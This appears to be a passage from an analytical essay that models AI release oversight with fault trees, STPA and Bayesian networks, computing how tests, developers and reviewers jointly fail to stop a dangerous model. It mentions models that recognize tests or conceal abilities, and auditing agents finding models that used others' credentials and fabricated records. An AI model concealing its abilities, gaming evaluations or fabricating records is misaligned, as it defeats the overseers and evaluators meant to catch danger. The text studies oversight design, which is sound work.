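Adding another evaluator of the same kind lengthens only the longest cut set. The single-event and two-event cut sets are unchanged, so an analyst who only counts overseers would overestimate the improvement. Adding the overseer in the last row lengthens all three cut sets, so no single event can then cause the top event.

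A real overseer that clearly belongs in the last row is hard to find. METR might belong in the second row if its employee-like access at Anthropic is as good in practice as described. Transluce's review of OpenAI's tests could make *c* less likely, but it doesn't add a channel that would still work if *c* occurred.

Watching what a model does in real use looks more promising. Vesely and colleagues argued for a similar change to a tank that could burst if its pump ran too long. A timer would cut the power if the pressure switch stuck. They criticized this design for monitoring the controls instead of the pressure, and suggested replacing the timer with a pressure relief valve. Similarly, a record of real use measures a model's behavior more directly than a test does.

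OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes monitoring during training and internal deployment, alongside fixed tests and adversarial audits. Internal use happens before public release, so something staff notice then could lead to an objection in time. But OpenAI holds the records, so an outside observer would still depend on *e*. Employees using a model to write software are also unlikely to discover that it would help someone make a biological weapon.

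The adversarial audits are harder to place in the fault tree. Infobae reports that OpenAI gives auditing agents a lot of computing power to search for failures, and that these agents found models using other people's credentials and fabricating records. A more determined search can evidently reveal serious problems, but a model might still recognize the audit as a test. Even simulations built from real conversations can be recognizable if the simulated tools return inconsistent answers.

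A victim may be able to report harm without tests or the developer's evidence. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack before OpenAI's monitoring flagged anything unusual, but the harm had already happened. Such a report could count as an objection to a wider release if the developer releases the model in stages and the victim can tell which model was responsible.

Employees who use a model every day might also qualify, since they can see its real behavior and some of the internal evidence. But they may defer to the safety team or fear the same managers, so *a1* and *a4* would often occur together.

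Adding a regulator with a different remit could help less than it seems. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) analyzed 480 AI incidents and flagged only 47 (9.8%) as non-compliant under two or more regulatory frameworks. This suggests that the frameworks mostly cover different problems, and the study concludes that having several "does not function as a safety net by default". For example, if a cybersecurity regulator fails to notice that a model can break into computer networks, a privacy regulator is unlikely to catch it. The study looked at incidents after deployment, so it is only indirect evidence about reviews before release.

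### The same tree with powers added

Suppose the internal team advises, the evaluator can only publish, and the regulator has a binding veto. Top event B, that the release is not stopped, then depends on two more basic events: *h*, that the developer would disregard the team's advice, and *n*, that nobody able to stop the release would act in time on the evaluator's publication.

```
B = (c + a1 + h) · (c + e + a2 + n) · (c + e + a3)
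  = c + a1·e + h·e + a1·a2·a3 + a1·n·a3 + h·a2·a3 + h·n·a3
```

| Minimal cut set | What defeats the regulator |
|---|---|
| {*c*} | The tests do not show the danger |
| {*a1*, *e*} | The developer withholds the evidence |
| {*h*, *e*} | The developer withholds the evidence |
| {*a1*, *a2*, *a3*} | Its own miss |
| {*a1*, *n*, *a3*} | Its own miss |
| {*h*, *a2*, *a3*} | Its own miss |
| {*h*, *n*, *a3*} | Its own miss |

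The regulator has to fail in every cut set, because its objection would stop the release. The team and the evaluator can object without stopping it. In {*h*, *n*, *a3*}, both see the danger and object, but the developer disregards the team and nobody acts on the evaluator's warning. The regulator then misses the danger, and the release goes ahead.

The veto also changes the importance of the regulator's mistakes. In the tree for A, *a2* and *a3* were equally important. The tree for B has seven events, so for any one event, the other six have 64 possible combinations of states. The regulator's miss is decisive in 9 of these and the evaluator's in 3.

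The pair {*h*, *e*} deserves particular attention because one decision by the developer could cause both events. A chief executive who overrules the safety team has a reason to keep its warning from the regulator. A law could make the warning harder to hide by requiring developers to send the regulator any internal recommendation against a release. The regulator might still misjudge the warning, but it would know that the team had objected.

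### A check with assumed numbers

To see how much the shared events matter, assume that, given a dangerous model, *c* has probability 0.05, *e* has probability 0.1 and each overseer's own miss has probability 0.2. Assume also that these five events are independent.

Of 1,000 dangerous models, 50 get past everyone because the tests fail. The team misses 190 of the other 950. The developer withholds decisive evidence about 19 of those 190, so the outsiders stay silent. Both outsiders miss about 7 of the remaining 171. Altogether, about 76 models reach the public without an objection, so the probability of A is about 0.076.

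An analyst who looked at each overseer separately would get a much lower figure. The internal team stays silent about 24% of dangerous models, and the evaluator and the regulator each stay silent about 31.6%. Multiplying these rates gives 0.24 × 0.316 × 0.316 ≈ 0.024. Each rate is correct, but multiplying them counts *c* as if it had to occur separately for each overseer, which makes oversight look about three times as good as it is.

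Even if the evaluator and the regulator never made mistakes of their own, A would fall only from 0.076 to 0.069. The four possible additions have very different effects, assuming that the new overseer's own miss also has a probability of 0.2:

| Fourth overseer | Probability of A |
|---|---|
| None | 0.076 |
| Another outside evaluator | 0.070 |
| An evaluator with an insider's access | 0.055 |
| Someone who watches real use through the developer's records | 0.034 |
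| Someone who depends on neither tests nor the developer's evidence | 0.015 |

Even a weak overseer in the last row would be worth having. If it missed 90% of dangerous models, A would be 0.068, slightly lower than with a second evaluator that missed 20%. This relies on the demanding assumption that the overseer's miss rate would still be 90% when the others had failed.

The shared events change the result less for B. If *h* is 0.5 and *n* is 0.9, as in the earlier example, the tree gives 0.201 and multiplying the three branch probabilities gives 0.183. Treating the adviser and the publisher as independent adds little false confidence because they stop so few releases on their own.

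### What the tree cannot settle

The structure doesn't show how likely *c* is. With the other assumed values unchanged, *c* accounts for most releases without objection only if its probability is above about 2.6%. If it were 0.1%, the pair {*a1*, *e*} would matter far more than *c*.

Vesely and colleagues rank cut sets by size because each extra failure usually makes a combination much less likely. This ranking is less reliable for oversight. If an overseer misses one dangerous model in five, requiring a second independent miss reduces the probability only fivefold, so a pair of common failures could easily be more likely than a single rare one.

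The tree also can't show a shared event that the analyst left out. To find such events, Vesely and colleagues suggest labeling each basic event with things that could link it to others, such as the equipment's manufacturer, location or operators. A cut set is suspect if all its events share a label. For AI oversight, the labels might include who supplied the copy of the model, who wrote the tests, who paid for the work and which AI system read the results.

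Both events in {*a1*, *e*} would have the developer's label. The same managers could rush the safety team and restrict what outsiders see. Suppose *e* still occurs for 10% of dangerous models, but only when the team misses the danger, so it accompanies half of those misses. The probability of A then rises from 0.076 to 0.149, although none of the five events is more common.

The three separate mistakes in {*a1*, *a2*, *a3*} could have a common cause too, such as the AI agents that overseers use to read test records. Choosing agents from different companies might not be enough to make the mistakes independent. Bengio and colleagues note that independently developed models may process information in similar ways and share vulnerabilities. If the agents shared a blind spot that hid another 2% of dangerous models from all three overseers, that blind spot would be a second single-event cut set,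 and A would rise from 0.076 to about 0.094.

Labels help only with causes that somebody thinks to list, and they could easily miss a change in behavior, such as overseers who relax because others are checking. After the search, the analyst still has to judge which suspect cut sets are real problems. Vesely and colleagues call this the most difficult and time-consuming step. Their students often made a simpler mistake with the pressure tank. They went straight from the burst tank to the pressure switch and left out a relay whose failure could burst the tank by itself.

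## Where does a fault tree misdescribe oversight?

The earlier comparison of four possible new overseers assumed that adding one would not change the existing overseers' miss rates. But people who know that somebody else is checking may check less carefully, in which case the comparison overstates how much each of the four would help.

### Reviewers who rely on one another

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear facilities. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan (2004) warned that this could backfire in three ways: common-mode error, overcompensation and social shirking.

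In a common-mode error, the extra component causes the system to fail, as when a new guard works for the attackers. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, cites a database in which guards committed 41% of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear facilities. Similarly, giving another evaluator a copy of a dangerous model creates another place to steal it from, though modeling theft would require a separate fault tree.

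Overcompensation means taking more risks because of added protection. In the oversight tree, it would affect the condition at the INHIBIT gate. If adding reviewers made a developer bolder, and the share of dangerous models among its planned releases rose from 5% to 10%, halving the overseers' combined miss rate would only offset that increase.

Social shirking is the most direct challenge to the AND gate, because each guard makes less effort when there are others. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, restates Sagan's model of it in numbers. A lone guard is 75% effective, and each added guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness, so a force of six is useless. Bunn then tries other assumptions. The table gives the chance that at least one guard is effective, if the guards are otherwise independent:

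| Guards | Each addition subtracts 15 points | Each addition multiplies effectiveness by 0.85 | Each addition multiplies it by 0.95 | A lone guard is 10% effective, and each addition multiplies this by 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 10% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% | 23% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% | 37% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% | 53% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% | 69% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% | 82% |

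Bunn finds the second column more plausible than the first, because many facilities employ large guard forces and their managers evidently don't think a handful of guards is useless. The last column allows for guards who encourage one another. Some guards at American plants said they would probably run from an attack because they would be hopelessly outgunned, but they might stay and fight alongside a larger force. An evaluator with doubts about a model might likewise find it easier to object if another evaluator shared those doubts.

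Bunn acknowledges that no public data showed which curve was right. Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated a generic security system in *How a System Backfires* and found support for two of Sagan's three mechanisms. Common-mode errors made the system backfire, while shirking made it inefficient and worsened the effect of those errors. A simulation can show that a mechanism is coherent, but it can't measure how strong that mechanism is among real guards or AI evaluators.

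Even in Sagan's pessimistic column, two guards are better than one. Suppose that a lone reviewer misses a dangerous model with probability *m*, and that each of two more relaxed reviewers misses it with probability *r*. If their misses are independent, both miss it with probability *r*², so the pair is better as long as *r* < √*m*. When *m* is 0.2, the break-even point is 0.447. Each reviewer could miss twice as many dangerous models as the lone reviewer, and the pair would still miss fewer (16% instead of 20%). For three reviewers, the break-even point is the cube root of *m*, or 0.585.

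The margin shrinks quickly if the reviewers tend to miss the same models. If each misses 40%, and the second misses 60% of the models that got past the first, both miss 0.4 × 0.6 = 24%, so the developer would be better off with one reviewer working alone.

A standard fault tree has no natural way to represent this effect. *Actual causality in fault trees* (Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2026) includes a tree for a canal lock in Utrecht that opens to let migrating fish through. Members of the public watch an underwater camera online and ring a virtual doorbell when they see a fish, and the lock's operator can watch the same camera. In the tree, the alert fails only if both the public and the operator fail to act. If the operator stopped watching because hundreds of people were online, the tree would look the same.

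The analyst could add a NOT gate, whose output occurs only if its input does not. Let *L* mean that reviewer 1 would miss the danger even when working alone, *R* that reviewer 1 misses it only because reviewer 2 is also checking, *M* that reviewer 2 misses it, and *W* that reviewer 2 has openly withdrawn. Nobody objects if:

```
(L + R·(not W)) · (W + M)  =  L·W + L·M + R·M·(not W)
```

Because of the last term, an extra failure can repair the system. If *R* and *M* have both occurred, nobody will object, but if reviewer 2 then withdraws as well, reviewer 1 becomes careful again and catches the danger. Engineers call such a tree noncoherent. Caltais and colleagues note that in a standard tree, a failed system stays failed however many more failures occur. Ruijters and Stoelinga warn that noncoherence often indicates a modeling error, but here it describes how people might really behave.

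A simpler solution is to draw one tree for the lone reviewer and another for the pair, and to estimate miss rates separately for each. The Handbook's advice to write "B occurs given the occurrence of A" then applies to a colleague's presence as well as a colleague's failure. For example, an event might be "the safety team misses the danger, knowing that an institute will also test the model".

That wording suggests a worse case, in which the institute drops out without the safety team knowing. If each reviewer misses a danger 40% of the time when they expect a second reviewer, the danger gets through 40% of the time when the second is absent without notice, compared with 20% for a reviewer who knows they are alone. At these assumed rates, assigning two reviewers is worse than assigning one if the second is absent without notice more than one time in six. An overseer that can't finish its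 work should tell the others before the launch, which takes little effort.

Analysts can also measure shirking. American nuclear facilities hold exercises in which mock attackers try to break in, and Bunn suggests using these to learn how guards' performance changes with the size of the force. He cautions that guards who know they are being tested will probably shirk less. For AI, an independent party could hide a known flaw in a model and give the model to some reviewers alone and to others in pairs, without telling them which model has the flaw.

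### Mild doubts and repeated reviews

Objections also vary in strength. An evaluator might have a slight reservation, prefer a delay, or be ready to resign over a launch, but the tree records only whether there was an objection. Vesely and colleagues admit that partial failures, such as a valve that opens halfway, are difficult to model. A fault's importance can also depend on the circumstances. In their chart of a man's drive to work, broken windshield wipers appear three times, as trivial in clear weather, a nuisance in light rain and serious in heavy rain. A reservation that hardly matters for a small trial could be a good reason not to publish a model's weights.

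The usual solution is a threshold, which the definition of an objection provides. This makes the tree workable but loses information, because three reviewers with serious reservations that fall short of the threshold count the same as three silent reviewers.

The developer could recover some of that information by treating two reservations as an objection. Suppose three independent reviewers each object to 60% of dangerous models, have a reservation about 30% and see no problem with the other 10%. Without the new rule, the probability that nobody objects to a dangerous model is 0.4³ = 0.064. With the rule, a dangerous model escapes objection only if nobody objects and at most one reviewer has a reservation, which has probability 0.1³ + 3 × 0.3 × 0.1² = 0.010. A voting gate can represent this rule. The rule would also block more safe models.

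A fault tree that models a single review understates the risk when a developer can change a rejected model and resubmit it. If the changes don't remove the danger and each review has an independent 20% chance of missing it, three attempts give the model a 49% chance of approval, the same as trying three auditors. A tree of one review gives 20%. The analyst can correct this with an OR gate over the submissions, but has to know how many there will be.

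Dynamic fault trees can represent more of the sequence, including failures that trigger others and spares that take over when a component fails. Ruijters and Stoelinga describe a system with a primary component, a backup and a switch that activates the backup. The oversight equivalent might be an evaluator, a substitute and a coordinator who calls the substitute. If the coordinator leaves and the evaluator then drops out, nobody calls the substitute. If the evaluator drops out first, the substitute is already working when the coordinator leaves, so evaluation continues. Because the order of events determines whether the system fails, analysts list cut sequences instead of cut sets.

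Tracking the order of events increases the number of states in the model. Three basic events can occur or not in 8 combinations, but a model that records their order has 16 states. The five events in the previous section's tree have 32 combinations, and recording their order raises this to 326 states. Dynamic trees also usually assume that components stay broken, whereas oversight depends on repairs, such as rerunning a faulty test. Ruijters and Stoelinga note that a gate that depends on order becomes ambiguous if a component can fail, recover and fail again.

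Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from the loops. As Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, explains, it treats an accident as a failure of control, which can happen even if no component breaks. The analysis has four stages:

1. Identify the losses to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Map who controls what, including the commands they give and the feedback they receive.
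3. Work out how each command could be unsafe.
4. Trace the scenarios that would lead to each unsafe command.

The third stage asks the same four questions about every command. Applied to a chief executive's power to stop a release, they might give:

| How the command can be unsafe | Hypothetical example | Where the fault trees put it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | The executive lets a dangerous release go ahead | Top event B |
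| Giving it causes harm | The stop keeps hospitals from using a safe model to fix security flaws | The separate tree for blocked safe models |
| It comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The stop comes after the first customers have access | B, if the event includes a deadline |
| It lasts too long or not long enough | The executive lifts the stop before anyone has checked the fix | B, if the analyst treats the revised model as a new release |

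The last row would be easy to miss in a fault tree, because the veto worked when the executive first used it. STPA would then examine the feedback. For example, the executive may have relied on a report about the fix from the team that wrote the fix.

STPA and fault trees work well together. STPA is better at finding events, while the fault tree shows which combinations of them are enough to cause the failure. The analyst can allow any number of rounds of the loop between the developer and the overseers, then use the tree to check whether anything prevents the launch on the release date.

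### When evidence is partly good

In the previous section's tree, event *c*, that the tests hide the danger from everyone, either occurs or doesn't, but real tests can be somewhat informative. A mediocre test might let a skilled evaluator notice the danger while making every overseer who uses it more likely to make a mistake.

A Bayesian network can represent this. It is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with a table for each variable that gives its probabilities for every combination of the variables pointing to it. A variable can have more than two values. Suppose that test quality influences three overseers, who are otherwise independent, and that all the numbers below are assumptions about dangerous models:

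| Test quality | How often it occurs | Each overseer's miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 70% | 10% |
| Mediocre | 25% | 30% |
| Poor | 5% | 90% |

Each overseer misses 19% of dangerous models on average. Multiplying the rates for three overseers gives a 0.7% chance that all three miss a dangerous model. The network gives 4.4%, about six times as much, even though a miss isn't certain at any level of test quality.

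The network also shows that an overseer is more likely to miss a dangerous model if earlier overseers have missed it. If the first overseer has missed the model, the tests were probably worse than average, so the second misses it 37% of the time. If both have missed it, the third does so 63% of the time. An analyst who knew only the 19% would greatly overestimate the protection from a third overseer.

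An analyst who starts with a fault tree can reuse it by converting it into a Bayesian network and relaxing the gates where the evidence justifies it. According to Ruijters and Stoelinga, the network can also take in failure rates for events in the middle of the tree. This is useful because many real systems record that a component failed without recording why. Similarly, in oversight, an outsider may know that an institute didn't object but not whether it lacked access or misread a result.

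A Bayesian network can require estimating many more probabilities than a fault tree. An AND gate with five inputs needs no probabilities beyond those of its inputs. A yes-or-no variable with five yes-or-no inputs needs 32, and one with five three-level inputs needs 243. Jackson and colleagues add that standard Bayesian networks can't contain feedback loops, so they don't solve the problem of repeated reviews. Participants in their workshop doubted that the available data justified more complex models, which can give a false sense of accuracy.

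One alternative is to keep the model small and show how uncertain its inputs are. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) ask experts for a most likely value and a range for each parameter, then run Monte Carlo simulations, which repeatedly draw values from the ranges to produce a spread of results. They use this method to estimate harm from AI misuse, such as the yearly cost of cyberattacks, but it could also be applied to an oversight tree. In the previous section's tree, the probability of A was 0.076 with *c* at 0.05. If *c* could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.2, the probability of A ranges from 0.037 to 0.222, which reflects the analyst's knowledge more accurately than a single number.

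Using ranges instead of single probabilities doesn't remove the problem of dependence. Suppose evaluators in general miss either 10% or 30% of dangerous models, and the two rates are equally likely. If a simulation draws a rate separately for each of three evaluators, all three miss a dangerous model 0.8% of the time on average, compared with 1.4% if it draws one rate and applies it to all three. Touzet and colleagues complain that published work on quantifying AI risk tends to overlook such dependencies.

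Murray and colleagues also explore using language models as estimators, since few people are experts in both AI and the relevant danger. For oversight, this risks circularity, because the estimator may share a blind spot with the AI model under review or with the AI agents that help the reviewers.

### Developers and models that adapt

Developers and AI models may change their behavior in response to checks, which a part such as a battery can't do. Bunn similarly distinguishes protecting against random accidents from protecting against intelligent people, who may think of something the designers did not. Jackson and colleagues report that most AI risk models describe a single point in time, even though attackers and defenders keep adapting to one another.

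Suppose evaluators publish a test that detects most models that are dangerous. A developer might train its next model on similar questions until it passes, without making it safer, and sincerely believe it had fixed the problem. A model could also learn to recognize the test. In either case, last year's results would be weak evidence of this year's miss rate.

Adaptation changes the probabilities in the tree but not its Boolean logic. {*c*} (the tests hide the danger) and {*a1*, *e*} (the safety team misses it and the developer withholds the evidence) are still cut sets. If adaptation raises the probability of *c* from 0.05 to 0.3 and nothing else changes, the same formula gives A a probability of 0.319 instead of 0.076. An analyst could still use the original cut sets, but the original estimate for A would be far too low.

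Adaptation even makes the cut sets more useful. For accidental failures, the analyst looks for the most likely cut set, but if someone might cause the failures deliberately, it matters more which cut set one party could bring about alone. A model that conceals its abilities can cause {*c*}, and a developer could cause both events in {*a1*, *e*}. The third cut set is harder to arrange because it requires three separate organizations to each make a mistake.

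Nuclear security regulators set a "design basis threat", a number of attackers with certain capabilities, and require facilities to be able to defeat it. Bunn points out that a guard force could be highly effective against three attackers and hopeless against ten, so its effectiveness means little until somebody specifies the threat.

An evaluator's miss rate is also incomplete unless it describes the models being tested. "Misses 20% of dangerous models" could become "misses 20% of dangerous models that try to hide their abilities and recognize half of the tests". Evaluators could check this rate by having a separate team train models to conceal a known ability. The standard for how strong an opponent to assume would need regular revision. Choosing it would be partly political, as it is for nuclear plants, because assuming a stronger opponent makes the defenses more expensive.

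However, the tree's logic is vulnerable to adaptation. A developer could persuade lawmakers to turn a veto into advice, which would change the gates and require the analyst to redraw the tree. It could also respond to strict release reviews by keeping its most dangerous models for internal use. That would lower the probability of A without necessarily making the public safer, so the analyst would have to consult the separate tree for internal use.

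### What the analyst leaves out

All the replies so far rely on the important events being on the list, but Vesely and colleagues write that the faults in a tree "are not exhaustive". They also warn that a decision based on a grossly mistaken model will be grossly mistaken too.

Incomplete coverage is a worse problem for AI than for a pump. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe thought that many current methods may in effect give a lower bound on risk, because they cover only some of the ways harm could occur. There is no objective test of whether a set of scenarios is sufficient. Even in cybersecurity, which has well-established lists of attack methods, coverage is partial.

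A lower bound can still help an analyst compare remedies or find the dominant causes of failure, but it is a poor basis for declaring a system safe. In the previous section's example, one overlooked blind spot raised A from 0.076 to about 0.094.

The result is a lower bound if the analyst has forgotten only failures and the other probabilities are right. But an analyst can also forget safeguards. The Commerce Department's order against Claude Fable 5 used a power that few people would have included in a tree of AI oversight, and an unlisted body with a similar power could stop a release beforehand. Leaving that body out would make B look more likely than it is.

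A standard fault tree is better at exposing a weakness than at proving that none exists, because incompleteness affects the first kind of finding much less. If {*c*} is a cut set, tests that hide the danger are enough to defeat every overseer, and adding a forgotten cause of silence to an overseer's OR gate cannot change that. But one forgotten event could refute the finding that no single event can defeat the system.

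Comparing models with different structures can help. Jackson and colleagues note that two models might disagree about the total damage yet agree on which remedy works best, and for some decisions that agreement matters more than the exact figure. If a fault tree and a Bayesian network both favor an overseer who depends on neither the tests nor the developer's evidence, the recommendation is stronger, unless the analyst built both from the same incomplete list.

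Incidents offer a more direct check. Caltais and colleagues point out that fault trees can help explain why a system failed as well as how it might fail. After a dangerous release, an investigator could mark which basic events occurred. If the top event has occurred but none of the minimal cut sets has, the tree is missing a cause or has the wrong gate. An analyst can do the same after a staged test with a deliberately flawed model, and so find some of the gaps without waiting for a harmful incident.
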